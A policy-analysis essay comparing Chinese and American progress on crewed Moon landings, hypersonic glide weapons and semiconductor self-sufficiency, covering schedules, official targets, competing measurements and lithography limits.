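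Other explanations are possible. Zhang Yulin gave an estimate in an interview, not an approved date. Chinese engineers showed a model of a new Moon rocket at an air show in November 2018, after Trump's order but four months before Pence's speech. The station was complete by the end of 2022, which freed engineers and money for the next project. The year 2030 is also the last of the fifteenth five-year plan, the sort of date Chinese planners choose anyway. The announcement came four years after Pence spoke, which is slow for an alarmed reaction. A landing "before 2030" could not beat an American landing in 2025 unless the Americans were late, though Chinese officials may well have expected that. No published document settles how much Artemis mattered.

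The evidence since 2023 is clearer. NASA has postponed its landing three times, from 2025 to 2028, while China has kept the same date. A program that followed the American pace might have slowed down when NASA fell behind. It is harder to rule out that China wanted to speed up and take advantage of the delays, because its engineers had no obvious way of going faster. In October 2025 Zhang Jingbo, spokesman for the China Manned Space Agency, which runs the program, acknowledged a heavy workload and a tight timeline for the flight tests, according to Qazinform's *China targets manned moon landing by 2030*.

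### The roadmap of autumn 2026

Wang Xiang, chief designer of the lunar program, presented the route to the landing at a symposium in Beijing on 31 October and 1 November 2026. Williams (2026) notes in *China Unveils Their Plan for a Crewed Moon Landing* that the main elements date from July 2023. China will use two Long March 10 rockets, each able to send about 27 tonnes toward the Moon. One will carry the lander, Lanyue, and the other will carry Mengzhou, a capsule with three astronauts. The two craft will dock in lunar orbit, and two astronauts will descend in the lander. They will stay for about three days and return to the capsule, which will take the crew home. Fan and Li (2026) give the same outline in *China aims for manned moon landing before 2030*, an article in the state newspaper Global Times, and describe the work as progressing steadily.

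Three uncrewed missions come first:

1. **Early 2027:** A smaller version of the rocket, the Long March 10A, launches Mengzhou to the Tiangong station. Engineers want to test the capsule in orbit and on its return through the atmosphere.
2. **2028:** The full Long March 10 flies for the first time and sends Lanyue to the Moon, where it lands and takes off again.
3. **2029:** Two rockets launch Mengzhou and Lanyue for a rehearsal of the whole mission except the crew's part in it.

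*China Presses Forward on Human Moon Landing Before 2030* (David, 2026) reproduces an interview in which Wang described two rules behind this sequence. Engineers test whatever they can near Earth before trying it at the Moon, and they fly each mission without a crew before flying it with one. Apollo, by contrast, sent up four crews before the first landing, two of them to the Moon. China plans no crewed flight around the Moon, so the first Chinese astronauts to leave low Earth orbit would also be the first to land. Its engineers have some reason to trust automatic flight, because in 2020 their robotic probe Chang'e 5 landed on the Moon, took off with samples and docked in lunar orbit.

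The schedule leaves little room for delay. Read strictly, "before 2030" means by 31 December 2029. China would then have to complete the rehearsal, study the results and carry out the landing within one year, launching four Long March 10 rockets after only one the year before. The Chinese phrase can also mean "by 2030", and officials may have chosen it for that reason. *China lays out plans to land astronauts on the moon 'before 2030'* (Wall, 2026) reproduces a post about a leaked slide from Wang's talk that puts the landing before the end of 2030, which gives the program up to twelve more months.

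Even with the extra year, each test depends on the one before. If each of the three had an 80 percent chance of flying in its planned year and succeeding, the chance that all three would do so would be about 51 percent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The real probabilities are unknown, but the first test has already slipped from 2026 to 2027. If the landing ran as late as the steps of Project 921 did, it would happen in 2030 or 2031 on the strict reading.

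The program has nevertheless made progress with its hardware. Engineers tested Mengzhou's escape system on the ground in June 2025 and in flight, on a prototype of the Long March 10, in February 2026. In 2025 they also tested the lander's descent and takeoff while it hung from cables. A related rocket, the Long March 10B, put a satellite in orbit on its first flight in July 2026. But neither the lunar version of the Long March 10 nor the lander has flown in space.

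### The American plan and its obstacles

In April 2026 four astronauts flew around the Moon on Artemis II. China's roadmap has no equivalent mission. The next flight, Artemis III in 2027, was originally supposed to land on the Moon, but NASA has changed it to a test in Earth orbit. Its Orion capsule will dock with test versions of two landers, a variant of SpaceX's Starship rocket and Blue Origin's Blue Moon. The landing is now planned for Artemis IV in 2028, and Jared Isaacman, the head of NASA, wants both companies to put astronauts on the Moon that year.

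Starship uses most of its propellant to reach orbit, so it has to refuel from several Starship tankers before going on to the Moon. Nobody has yet moved that much propellant between spacecraft in orbit. SpaceX plans to demonstrate a transfer in early 2027 and must then land a Starship on the Moon without a crew. In November 2026 it caught a returning upper stage with the arms of its launch tower, which should help it prepare tankers quickly.

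Blue Origin grounded its New Glenn rocket in April after a launch left a satellite in the wrong orbit. In May, another New Glenn exploded during an engine test and badly damaged the rocket's only launch pad. Nautilus (2026) reports that flights may resume in January 2027. Blue Origin still plans to land two smaller uncrewed craft on the Moon by the end of that year.

Isaacman calls landing by 2028 "extraordinarily difficult". Nautilus considers the American date more likely to slip than the Chinese one, because the American landing depends on two companies' unproven technology. This seems right, although a one-year slip would still leave the two countries' landing dates close together. The Chinese design needs two launches and no refueling, so fewer things have to work. But it puts much less on the surface than Starship could, and NASA chose Starship partly because it wants to carry heavy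 cargo to a base later.

### Who is racing whom

Chinese officials have denied for decades that they are in a race. Deng ruled one out in 1978, officials did so again in 2007, and the foreign ministry has since told reporters that China does not want a space race with any country. These denials have some value as evidence because they are consistent with the target date for the landing, which has not moved since 2023. But they are also convenient, because China would lose less face by coming second if it had denied racing.

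Kulacki and Lewis suggest that China wanted to join the leading space powers but did not need to beat them. People in the Chinese program told them that China wanted "a place for one's mat", which means much the same as a seat at the table. Chinese planners took their technical cues from the leading programs, and they were driven more by fear of falling behind than by hope of a propaganda success. This motive fits the first crewed flight and the space station well, but it fits the lunar landing less well now, since China could be the first country to land people on the Moon this century.

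Being first might also bring a practical advantage. Both countries want bases near the lunar south pole, where dark craters hold ice and only a few sites have enough sunlight. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars countries from claiming territory on the Moon, but the first to operate there will influence how others behave. The United States has persuaded 76 countries to sign the Artemis Accords, which provide for temporary safety zones around each country's activities. China has not signed and is planning a research station with Russia.

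American officials, by contrast, say openly that they are racing. When Pence moved the landing up from 2028 to 2024, he cited China's robotic landing on the far side of the Moon a few months earlier. In October 2025 NASA's acting head, Sean Duffy, said he would open SpaceX's lander contract to competitors because the company was behind schedule and the United States was in a race with China. According to *China Plans “Two Launches, Lunar Orbit Rendezvous” to Land Taikonauts on Moon* (Smith, 2026), Isaacman wants to land before the Chinese do. At an October 2026 press conference about speeding up Artemis, he blamed the narrow lead on institutional inertia and decades of decisions in the United States.

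There is more evidence in the lunar programs of Americans reacting to China than of the reverse. But China is not the only reason for the American dates. Pence's 2024 target would have fallen in Trump's second term if Trump had won in 2020, and 2028 is the last full year of his current term.

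## Hypersonic weapons while American programs stalled

NASA kept working on its lunar landing while it moved the date. American work on hypersonic weapons, which maneuver while flying at more than five times the speed of sound, came much closer to stopping. Between December 2011 and September 2017, the United States attempted one flight of a prototype glide weapon, and safety officers destroyed it four seconds after launch. China made at least seven flights of such prototypes in the same period.

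### How a glider differs from a ballistic warhead

Hypersonic weapons differ from ballistic missiles mainly in how they fly, not in how fast. The warhead of an intercontinental ballistic missile reaches about 20 times the speed of sound, or Mach 20, but once its rocket burns out, it coasts through space on an arc, so brief radar tracking is enough to predict where it will land. A hypersonic glide vehicle also starts on a rocket, but it soon re-enters the upper atmosphere and glides there for most of its flight, using lift to change course. The other main type of hypersonic weapon is a cruise missile with an engine that takes in air.

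The glider's lower path also keeps it behind the curve of the Earth for longer. A radar near the target can detect a warhead at a height of 400 kilometers from about 2,200 kilometers away, but a glider at 50 kilometers from only about 800 kilometers away. At 2.5 kilometers per second, the glider covers that distance in just over five minutes. Defenders may have time for only one attempt to shoot it down, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Hypersonic Weapons* (2025). They also don't know which target the glider is heading for. The interceptors that protect the American mainland can't stop it, because they hit warheads in space.

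Defenders can still stop some gliders. Air resistance slows a glider, so it may arrive more slowly than a ballistic warhead. The physicist James Acton thinks engineers could adapt THAAD, an American system that protects a small area, to intercept gliders. Covering the whole United States would take an unaffordable number of batteries.

### The American program

In June 2002 President George W. Bush took the United States out of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, a 1972 agreement with Moscow that had kept both sides' missile defenses small. His administration also planned for prompt global strike, the ability to hit a target anywhere on Earth within an hour with a non-nuclear weapon. The Pentagon first wanted to put conventional warheads on submarine missiles. Lora Saalman explains in *Prompt Global Strike* (2014) that research moved to gliders because critics feared another country would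 mistake a launch for a nuclear attack.

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, flew a glider called HTV-2 in April 2010 and August 2011 and lost contact with it both times after about nine minutes. An Army glider with a shorter range flew successfully in November 2011, but its second flight, in August 2014, lasted four seconds. In the mid-2010s the Pentagon asked Congress for less than $100 million a year for prompt global strike.

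In 2018, Congress ordered the Pentagon to speed up its work on hypersonic weapons. The Congressional Research Service attributes the new interest partly to Russian and Chinese progress. Michael Griffin, the Pentagon's head of research, told senators that year that the United States had neither comparable weapons nor a defense against them. The Pentagon's request for hypersonic research reached 6.9 billion dollars for 2025, then fell to 3.9 billion for 2026.

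| Weapon | Type | Status at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dark Eagle (Army) | Glider launched from trucks | First battery ready, the Army says |
| Conventional Prompt Strike (Navy) | The same glider, for destroyers and submarines | Flight tests for the first destroyer due in 2027, two years late |
| ARRW (Air Force) | Glider launched from bombers | In production since a contract in September 2026 |
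| HACM (Air Force) | Cruise missile launched from aircraft | Development continues, with work planned until 2029 |
| HCSW (Air Force) | Glider launched from bombers | The Air Force cancelled it in 2020 |
| HALO (Navy) | Anti-ship missile launched from aircraft | The Navy cancelled it because of its cost |

ARRW failed three tests in a row before it succeeded in 2022, and after another failure in 2023 the Air Force seemed ready to abandon it. Harper (2026) reports in *Air Force launches next phase of hypersonic missile program* that the service has since revived it with a $694 million contract. Defence Industry Europe's *Congressional report examines hypersonic weapons development and strategic implications* covers the end of HALO.

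The evidence that Dark Eagle is ready comes from the Army. Lieutenant General Frank Lozano, who runs the program, called the first battery "fully fielded" in an interview on 19 November, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). The Army had promised it first for 2023 and then for September 2025. In October, Bloomberg reported that the battery was still incomplete. Asked about this, Lozano said the situation changes quickly, according to UA.News' *US Army declares first hypersonic battery ready*. The battery has four launchers with two missiles each. In March, the Pentagon's test office said it would not have enough data to judge the weapon's combat effectiveness until early 2027 (Bloomberg's *Pentagon Test Office Needs More Data On New Hypersonic Missile*).

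Production is also slow. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reported in July that the Army and Navy had paused production to fix problems found in testing. Baird Maritime's *Delays impede hypersonic missile integration on US Navy's Zumwalt-class destroyers* summarizes the audit, which found that the Pentagon had no overall strategy for an effort costing at least $50 billion. Chinese state television reported the findings within three days, including the estimate that the manufacturer could build only six or seven missiles a year instead of twelve.

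### The Chinese program

Qian Xuesen, the rocket scientist who put missiles into China's twelve-year science plan, proposed a gliding rocket vehicle in the late 1940s, while working in the United States. But Chinese research on the military uses of hypersonic flight lagged far behind American and Russian work until the government invested heavily in the 2010s, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *China's Hypersonic Missiles*. Western analysts believe that hypersonic vehicles were one of the secret military megaprojects in the 2006–2020 science plan. If so, planners had made them a priority before the first HTV-2 flew.

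The first known Chinese glider flight took place on 9 January 2014. American officials called the vehicle WU-14 and later DF-ZF. By April 2016 China had flown it seven times. It then tested the glider on the DF-17, the missile intended to carry it, which has a range of about 1,600 to 2,400 kilometers. China showed the DF-17 at the parade for the seventieth anniversary of the People's Republic on 1 October 2019, and the Pentagon believes it entered service in 2020.

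In the summer of 2021 a Chinese Long March rocket carried a glider into space and nearly around the world before the glider descended through the atmosphere toward a target in China. A weapon that enters low orbit and comes down before completing one orbit is a fractional orbital bombardment system. The Soviet Union deployed one from 1969 to 1983, but without gliders. Such a weapon can approach the United States from the south, while most American warning radars and interceptors face missiles coming over the Arctic. The Chinese foreign ministry described the flight as a routine test of a space vehicle. The Pentagon did not accept this, and General Mark Milley, the top American officer, said it was very close to a "Sputnik moment".

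China has not announced that it has deployed such a system. Chen reports in *Can China launch hypersonic glider from satellite?* that researchers in China's missile force have since claimed in a study that gliders could strike from platforms in space within half an hour, but no such weapon is known. The Pentagon thinks the DF-27, which has a longer range than the DF-17, probably also has a version with a glider. At a parade in September 2025, China showed several hypersonic anti-ship missiles.

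| Year | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Leaves the missile defense treaty | No known glider flight |
| 2006 | Congress refuses to pay for ordinary warheads on submarine missiles | Science plan to 2020 begins, probably with a hypersonic project |
| 2010–2011 | HTV-2 fails twice; the Army glider succeeds once | No known glider flight |
| 2014 | The Army glider fails | First three known glider flights |
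| 2015–2016 | No flight of a glide weapon | Four more flights |
| 2017 | The Navy flies a glider in October | Two flights of the glider on the DF-17 in November |
| 2018 | Congress orders faster development | Tests of an experimental Mach 6 vehicle and three research models |
| 2019–2020 | A glider for both the Army and Navy flies in 2020 | DF-17 on parade, then in service |
| 2021 | ARRW fails three times | Glider released after a nearly complete orbit |
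| 2024 | First complete Army and Navy missile flies successfully | No major first |
| 2025–2026 | ARRW production starts; first Dark Eagle battery | New anti-ship missiles on parade |

### Missile defenses, or bases and ships

On one account, the Chinese program is a response to American missile defenses and strike plans. Tong Zhao, a nuclear expert cited by the Congressional Research Service, wrote that most experts consider the need to counter American military technology, such as missile defenses, the main reason for China's interest in hypersonic weapons. The fear is that too few Chinese missiles would survive a first strike and get past the defenses, and the same fear probably shaped China's new silo fields. In *Conventional Challenges to Strategic Stability* (2018), Zhao writes that mutual vulnerability with the United States is of the highest importance to Chinese decision-makers.

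This fear is reasonable for a country with a small nuclear force. The United States has 44 interceptors against long-range missiles. If it fired four at each incoming warhead, it could engage 11. That would hardly matter to Russia, but it could matter to a country that expected only a dozen or so warheads to survive a first strike. A glider evades these interceptors, and one released from orbit can also avoid the radars. The 2021 test is therefore the best evidence for this account, since the weapon flew most of the way around the world, much farther than it would need to fly to hit a base in Japan.

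The other account is that China wanted gliders for a regional war. The DF-17, the first hypersonic weapon it fielded, can reach Japan, South Korea and Taiwan but not Guam or the American mainland. It is therefore useful for attacking nearby American bases and keeping American forces out of a war over Taiwan. Some analysts also expect China to put gliders on the DF-21 and DF-26, its missiles for regional targets, including ships. Since China had been building regional missiles for years, it might have added gliders whatever the Americans did about missile defense.

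The two accounts can be reconciled. China already had ballistic missiles that could hit an undefended base, and gliders are harder to build. A glider can extend a rocket's range, but its main advantage is against a base or ship with missile defenses, and the United States had been putting such defenses in the region. Without them, China probably still would have wanted regional missiles, but it would have had much less reason to put gliders on them. The targets are largely American even in the second account, but China was responding to American forces that had been in Asia for decades rather than to a new program.

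The timing of the treaty exit fits both accounts. Twelve years passed between the exit and the first known flight, a plausible time for developing a new kind of weapon. But Chinese specialists had studied American missile defenses since before 1994, so the exit at most strengthened an existing worry. Russia's case is clearer because President Vladimir Putin said publicly that he was building new weapons in response to American missile defenses. No Chinese leader has given a comparable explanation.

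### What Chinese specialists wrote

Chinese technical and military journals help fill this gap. In her 2014 study, Saalman found more than 4,000 Chinese articles on boost-glide technology and 7,000 on hypersonic technology, against about 2,000 on missile defense. Some of the difference must come from aerodynamics research unrelated to weapons. But military writers described American prompt global strike as a "revolutionary" change and as the spear that went with the shield of missile defense. They feared it as a first-strike weapon and also studied it as a model.

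A second survey, *Factoring Russia into the US–Chinese Equation on Hypersonic Glide Vehicles* (Saalman 2017), covered 1,675 Chinese texts. About a quarter of the technical studies focused on American missile defenses, and roughly half dealt with countering or developing longer-range systems, such as space planes. Saalman concluded that Western analysts paid too much attention to regional uses and that China was working toward gliders with longer ranges and nuclear warheads. The 2021 test proved her right about the range. Just over half of the texts mentioned Russia, which Chinese engineers were also following.

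Many of the authors were graduate students and university researchers, who did not choose China's weapons. The DF-17's designers probably would not have published its intended targets. The texts are therefore better evidence of what Chinese engineers worried about and learned from than of why the leadership paid for a particular missile. Chinese engineers seem to have taken much of their research agenda from abroad in the hypersonic program, as they did in the 863 Program.

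Saalman also noticed that Chinese flight tests often came soon after American ones, and that the April 2016 test followed a Russian test by days. The first flight of the DF-17 with a glider, on 1 November 2017, came two days after the US Navy's glider flight. Two days is too short to prepare a missile test, so at most Chinese officials held back a test that was ready until a rival had gone first. That would change the date of the test but not the speed of the program. Most of the glider flights also do not fit the pattern, because the United States attempted only one flight of its own during the first seven Chinese ones.

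### What the American stall can show

Chinese engineers did not match their pace to American work on gliders. They made seven flights in 27 months, while the American program was barely active. Both flights of the American HTV-2 glider had failed, so if the Chinese had been waiting for the Americans to show that a long-range glider worked, they would have had no reason to hurry.

American missile defense kept expanding while the glider programs stalled. In 2013 the Obama administration decided to increase the number of interceptors from 30 to 44, and the military installed the last of them in November 2017, under President Trump. In 2016 Washington and Seoul agreed to station the THAAD missile defense system in South Korea, which alarmed Chinese experts because they thought its radar could help track China's long-range missiles. China would have continued its glider work whether it was reacting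 to these defenses or following its own timetable. The American stall in gliders therefore shows that China was not copying the American pace, but it does not show whether China was reacting to other American actions.

Chinese analysts also doubted that the Americans had stalled. Two researchers at a Beijing institute noted that both HTV-2 flights had failed and that DARPA planned no third, but wrote, "Obviously, abandonment is unlikely." Saalman found that Chinese journals still discussed American programs that had ended long ago, such as the X-20, a space plane the Pentagon cancelled in 1963, because many authors believed that American military programs never truly end. These authors also counted the X-37B, an unmanned space plane that flew successfully, as part of the same effort. Congress proved the skeptics right in 2018. The Chinese may have kept up their pace partly because they thought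 the Americans were still competing.

The American speed-up after 2018 is a weak second test of whether China follows the American pace. It cannot have caused the DF-17, which China was already flying in 2017. The 2021 flight test came only three years after Congress acted, so most of the work on it probably began earlier. The anti-ship missiles of 2025 appeared late enough for American spending to have influenced them, but there is no public evidence that it did.

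China tested quickly partly because it had invested in facilities. A large wind tunnel near Beijing can reproduce flight at Mach 5 to 9, and in 2023 the country reportedly finished another that reaches Mach 30. An American study in 2014 found no facility in the United States that could test a full-size vehicle above Mach 8 for as long as a real flight lasts. Pentagon testers have since complained about a shortage of flight corridors and tracking equipment. Money can fix these shortages, but only slowly, so the low budgets before 2018 held the American program back for years afterwards.

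### Whether China was ahead

Mark Gunzinger, a former Pentagon official, told Harper that China had "stolen a march" on the United States. Others object that a country cannot fall behind in a race it has not entered. American critics say hypersonic weapons have no clear mission and that the United States can deter its rivals without them. As of August 2025, the Pentagon was still building prototypes and had not committed to buying any of them in the long term.

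The United States had less need for gliders. It has thousands of nuclear warheads, and neither Russia nor China has a defense that could stop a large attack. It can also strike China with stealth bombers and cruise missiles from nearby bases and ships, while China has no bases near the United States. Until 2019, a treaty with Moscow also barred it from having ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers, the class China was building most. China had more to gain from gliders because its nuclear force was small and American missile defenses were deployed around it.

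The two countries were also building different weapons. The Pentagon's gliders are meant to destroy targets by the force of impact rather than with nuclear warheads, so they have to hit almost exactly. China may put nuclear warheads on some of its gliders, and Acton has estimated that a nuclear glider would still be effective if it were 10 or even 100 times less accurate. A successful Chinese flight therefore does not necessarily mean that China has solved the accuracy problem American engineers are working on, though the DF-17 probably needs good accuracy too, since many analysts expect it to carry conventional warheads.

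Some of the numbers behind the alarm are also doubtful. Griffin said in 2018 that China had carried out 20 times as many hypersonic tests as the United States. The Americans had attempted about nine flights of large prototypes in the preceding decade, including four of an experimental cruise vehicle. Twenty times as many would be about 180, but outsiders knew of about nine flights of China's DF-ZF. Griffin may have included small research models or ground tests, and he was asking Congress for money at the time.

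The objection is convincing for the years before 2018, when the United States had put little money into gliders and had set no date for fielding one, but it is much weaker after that. The Army wanted a battery by 2023 but needed until late 2026 to field one, and Lozano has said that Dark Eagle could hit "mainland China from Guam", according to TWZ's *New Dark Eagle Hypersonic Weapon Details Emerge*. Since 2018 the Americans have wanted a regional glider much like the one China has had since 2020, so China's lead of about six years in fielding one is real. American leaders made hypersonic weapons a priority partly because China and Russia had them, and this influence is better documented than any that American gliders had on the Chinese schedule.

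## Semiconductor self-sufficiency targets and what was achieved

China could develop its gliders with its own rockets and wind tunnels, but it cannot yet make the most advanced computer chips on its own because the machines for making them come from a few companies in the Netherlands, Japan and the United States. Since 2018 the American government has kept more and more of those machines away from Chinese factories. Washington has influenced the pace of this program more directly than that of any other.

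Chinese leaders have wanted a chip industry since the twelve-year science plan of 1956. VerWey (2019), in *Chinese Semiconductor Industrial Policy*, blames the failures of the following decades on vague goals, badly run state companies and a shortage of skilled people. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan also started late, but their companies concentrated on a narrow segment, such as memory chips or contract manufacturing, and learned from American firms. About 19,000 American-trained technicians returned to Taiwan between 1980 and 1988. VerWey adds that none of the three faced American export controls.

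### Where 40 and 70 percent come from

Journalists and officials usually quote Chinese chip self-sufficiency targets of 40 percent by 2020 and 70 percent by 2025. None of the three relevant official documents, which date from 2014 and 2015, sets those targets for chips specifically.

The State Council issued guidelines for the chip industry in June 2014, and The Wire China's *Big Fund* (2025) gives their targets in English. Officials wanted the industry's sales to exceed 350 billion yuan in 2015 and then to grow by more than 20 percent a year until 2020. They wanted factories to mass-produce chips with a 32 or 28 nanometer process by 2015 and a 16 or 14 nanometer process by 2020. (A smaller number means a newer process that fits more transistors on a chip, though the number no longer measures any actual part of the chip.) They wanted the main branches of the industry to reach an advanced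 international level by 2030. The targets did not include a self-sufficiency percentage.

*Made in China 2025*, the industrial strategy that the State Council issued in May 2015, set targets for China to be able to supply 40 percent of its "core basic components and key basic materials" itself by 2020 and 70 percent by 2025. The targets appear in a box about strengthening the foundations of industry, and the industries named include space equipment, power transmission, trains and household appliances. The targets may cover chips, since the Chinese word for components can include electronic ones. But China could in principle reach 70 percent with bearings, valves and alloys while still importing nearly all its advanced chips.

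Former industry minister Li Yizhong later used the figures in this broader way. According to the South China Morning Post, he said that China made about a third of the key components it needed and would reach 40 percent by 2020 and 75 percent by 2025. Most others applied the numbers to chips. *Countdown* (Liu, 2019) describes a meeting where Chinese chip executives discussed how far the country was from 40 percent. The American Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) still treats 70 percent as a chip target.

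In August 2020, when the State Council announced new support for the chip industry, Chinese state media presented 70% self-sufficiency in chips as an official target. Chen (2020), in *Self-sufficiency rate of China's chip industry to reach 70%*, attributed the goal to the State Council, and a commentator in the Global Times (2020) wrote that the new policy contained it. The policies were tax cuts and other incentives, so the figure may have come from the older strategy rather than a new decision. By then, though, Chinese companies and officials were treating it as a real goal.

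Actual percentages for chips appear in a technical roadmap that an advisory committee under a vice premier published in the autumn of 2015. *Roadmap of Major Technical Domains for Made in China 2025* (2020), a translation by Georgetown University's CSET, gives them as 41 percent of domestic demand in 2015, 49 percent in 2020 and 75 percent in 2030. It has no figure for 2025, but a steady rise from 2020 to 2030 would put it at 62 percent, so even the chip planners did not expect 70 percent that year. The committee also wanted Chinese companies to supply 40 percent of the phone chips sold in China, but by 2025 rather than 2020.

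The roadmap is formally non-binding, but the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, treats it as semi-official in its scorecard *Made in China 2025* (2025) because senior officials endorsed it. The roadmap's chip targets were unrealistic from the start. Kim and VerWey (2019), in *The Potential Impacts of the Made in China 2025 Roadmap*, found that they rested on "highly questionable assumptions".

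### Counting 2021 in four ways

The self-sufficiency rate is the share of China's chip demand that chips made in China meet. The answer depends on whose chips one counts.

The Chinese chip market was worth $186.5 billion in 2021, according to figures from the research firm IC Insights that Shen reported in the Taiwanese technology newspaper DIGITIMES. Factories in China made $31.2 billion worth of chips, equal to 16.7 percent of the market. Most of that came from plants owned by foreign companies, such as TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea. Chinese-owned companies made only $12.3 billion worth, or 6.6 percent of the market.

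A third method is to count chips by designer. The China Semiconductor Industry Association put Chinese chip designers' 2021 sales at 452 billion yuan, about $70 billion. That would be 38 percent of the market, although TSMC made many of these chips in Taiwan and some went to customers abroad.

| What counts as Chinese in 2021 | Value | Share of a $186.5 billion market |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that Chinese-owned companies made in China | $12.3 billion | 6.6% |
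| Chips that any company made in China | $31.2 billion | 16.7% |
| Sales of chip designers in China, wherever the chips were made | About $70 billion | 38% |
| Sales of designers, factories and packaging companies together | About $162 billion | 87% |

The last figure is useless as a self-sufficiency rate because it can count the same chip when the factory bills the designer for making it, again when another company bills for packaging it, and a third time when the designer sells it. Something similar may explain the roadmap's implausible starting point of 41 percent for 2015. The committee put Chinese output that year at $48.3 billion, close to the whole industry's combined sales of about $57 billion. By IC Insights' count, factories in China met 12.7 percent of demand in 2011 and still only 15.9 percent in 2020.

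The denominator of the self-sufficiency rate is debatable too. Many of the chips China buys go into phones and computers for export, so the country itself uses far fewer chips than the market figure includes.

Security planners have good reason to prefer the lowest figure, because the American government can tell a foreign owner to stop supplying a plant or its customers. The middle figure is a better measure of jobs and factories. *Made in China 2025*, from the Beijing business school CKGSB, gives a much higher estimate by Zhaopeng Xing, a strategist at the bank ANZ, who said that domestic chips had replaced about 80 percent of imports. That success is mostly limited to chips of 28 nanometers and above, so his estimate is hardly comparable with the others.

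### Targets and results

Chinese companies did much better on the targets of 2014, which concerned sales and manufacturing processes, than on the market shares of 2015.

| Target | Result | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines: sales above 350 billion yuan in 2015 | About 361 billion | China Semiconductor Industry Association |
| Guidelines: mass production at 32/28 nm by 2015 | Achieved late | Annual reports of SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker |
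| Guidelines: sales growth above 20% a year to 2020 | Just under 20% | Calculated from the association's totals |
| Guidelines: mass production at 16/14 nm by 2020 | 14 nm in production by mid-2020 | DIGITIMES |
| *Made in China 2025*: 40% of basic components and materials by 2020, 70% by 2025 | No agreed measure | None |
| Roadmap: 49% of chip demand in 2020 | 15.9% or 16.6%; 5.9% from Chinese-owned companies | IC Insights, in Semiconductor Digest; the Commission for 16.6% |
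| Roadmap: half of chip-making equipment by 2020 | 16% in the third quarter of 2024 | The Commission |
| Roadmap: 21% of the world chip market in 2020 | 11% of world value added in 2022 | The Commission |
| Popular version: 70% of chip demand in 2025 | About 30% expected | The Commission |

The 30 percent for 2025 is the Commission's expectation, published in November of that year, and is much higher than IC Insights' earlier forecast of 19.4 percent. China may have sped up after 2020, but the two figures probably also count different things, so the gap between them is weak evidence that it did.

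China's gains are clearer in mature, or foundational, chips, which are made at 28 nanometers and above and used in cars, washing machines and weapons. Chinese companies had 19 percent of the world's capacity for foundational logic chips in 2015 and 33 percent in 2023. According to the Commission, Chinese capacity in mature chips grew more than four times as fast as world demand over those years. In early 2024 SMIC became the world's third-largest contract manufacturer, though with only 6 percent of the industry's revenue.

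### Printing lines narrower than the machine allows

China's worst bottleneck in advanced chips is lithography. A lithography machine shines light through a mask that carries the circuit pattern, and lenses or mirrors shrink the pattern and project it onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating. Chipmakers measure fineness by the half-pitch, which is half the distance from one line to the next. The smallest half-pitch a machine can print in one exposure is

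*R* = *k* × *λ* / *NA*,

where *λ* is the wavelength of the light, *NA* describes how wide a cone of light the optics gather, and *k* depends on the process but cannot go below 0.25.

The best machines China can buy use deep ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometers, and a film of water under the lens raises *NA* to 1.35. Their half-pitch limit is therefore 36 nanometers (0.25 × 193 / 1.35), though real machines reach about 38. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers. With an *NA* of 0.33, their limit is about 10 nanometers, and in practice they reach 13. The finest wiring on a "7-nanometer" chip has a half-pitch of about 20 nanometers, which an EUV machine can print directly but a deep ultraviolet machine cannot.

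Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells EUV machines. SMIC ordered one in 2018, but the Dutch government, under American pressure, did not let ASML ship it.

Chipmakers can get around the limit with multiple patterning. Engineers print a coarse set of lines, coat the sides of each line with a thin film, and remove the original lines. Two films remain for every line, so a half-pitch of 38 nanometers becomes 19. Repeating the process halves it again. TSMC made its first 7-nanometer chips this way in 2018, before it had enough EUV machines, so Chinese engineers knew it could work. Analysts found SMIC's version in a Bitcoin-mining chip in 2022. In August 2023 the telecommunications company Huawei put a 7-nanometer SMIC processor in a new phone.

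Each extra round of patterning lowers the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, because it adds steps in which a particle or a misalignment of a few nanometers can ruin a chip. If defects fall at random with a density of *D* per square centimeter, a chip with an area of *A* square centimeters works with probability *e*^(−*A* × *D*). With hypothetical densities of 0.1 for a good process and 0.25 for a worse one, a phone processor of 1 square centimeter has a yield of 90 percent in the good process and 78 percent in the worse one. For a large AI processor of 6.5 square centimeters, the yield falls from 52 to 20 percent. The worse process is therefore a much bigger problem for makers of AI chips than for phone makers.

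Chipmakers keep their actual yields secret, but in February 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the yield of Huawei's AI processors had risen from 20 to nearly 40 percent in a year. About 80 processors of that size fit on a standard wafer, so SMIC would have been getting about 32 working ones from each. Huawei can afford the low yield because it has state support and customers who can't buy from TSMC. But every failed chip uses up time on deep ultraviolet machines that SMIC may not be able to replace.

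### Lithography, memory and AI chips at the end of 2025

In the 2015 roadmap, the committee planned for Chinese lithography machines to advance from 90 nanometers to immersion, which uses a film of water, and finally to EUV. Chinese companies have fallen behind this plan. In 2024 the industry ministry recommended a Chinese machine with a resolution of 65 nanometers, much coarser than the 38 nanometers of ASML's immersion machines. SMIC was testing a Chinese immersion machine by the autumn of 2025.

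Reuters reported in December 2025 that a secret project in Shenzhen that employed former ASML engineers had built a prototype EUV machine earlier that year. The machine produced EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. ASML took almost two decades to go from prototype to volume production. Chinese engineers can go faster because they know which design works, but precise mirrors, which ASML buys from the German company Zeiss, have been among their main problems.

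Memory is a stronger field for China. Yangtze Memory makes the flash chips that store data in phones, and KrASIA's *'Made in China' chip drive falls far short of 70% self-sufficiency* names it as a beneficiary of the national chip fund. The company had 232-layer chips on sale in 2022, about when the world leaders did. Flash makers gain capacity by stacking layers rather than by printing finer lines, so they depend less on EUV. CXMT, which makes the working memory of computers, was selling the current generation, DDR5, by early 2025. At the end of that year it was still developing HBM3, a type of high-bandwidth memory that SK Hynix had started to produce more than three years earlier. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, and the shortage of it may limit China's output of AI processors as much as lithography does.

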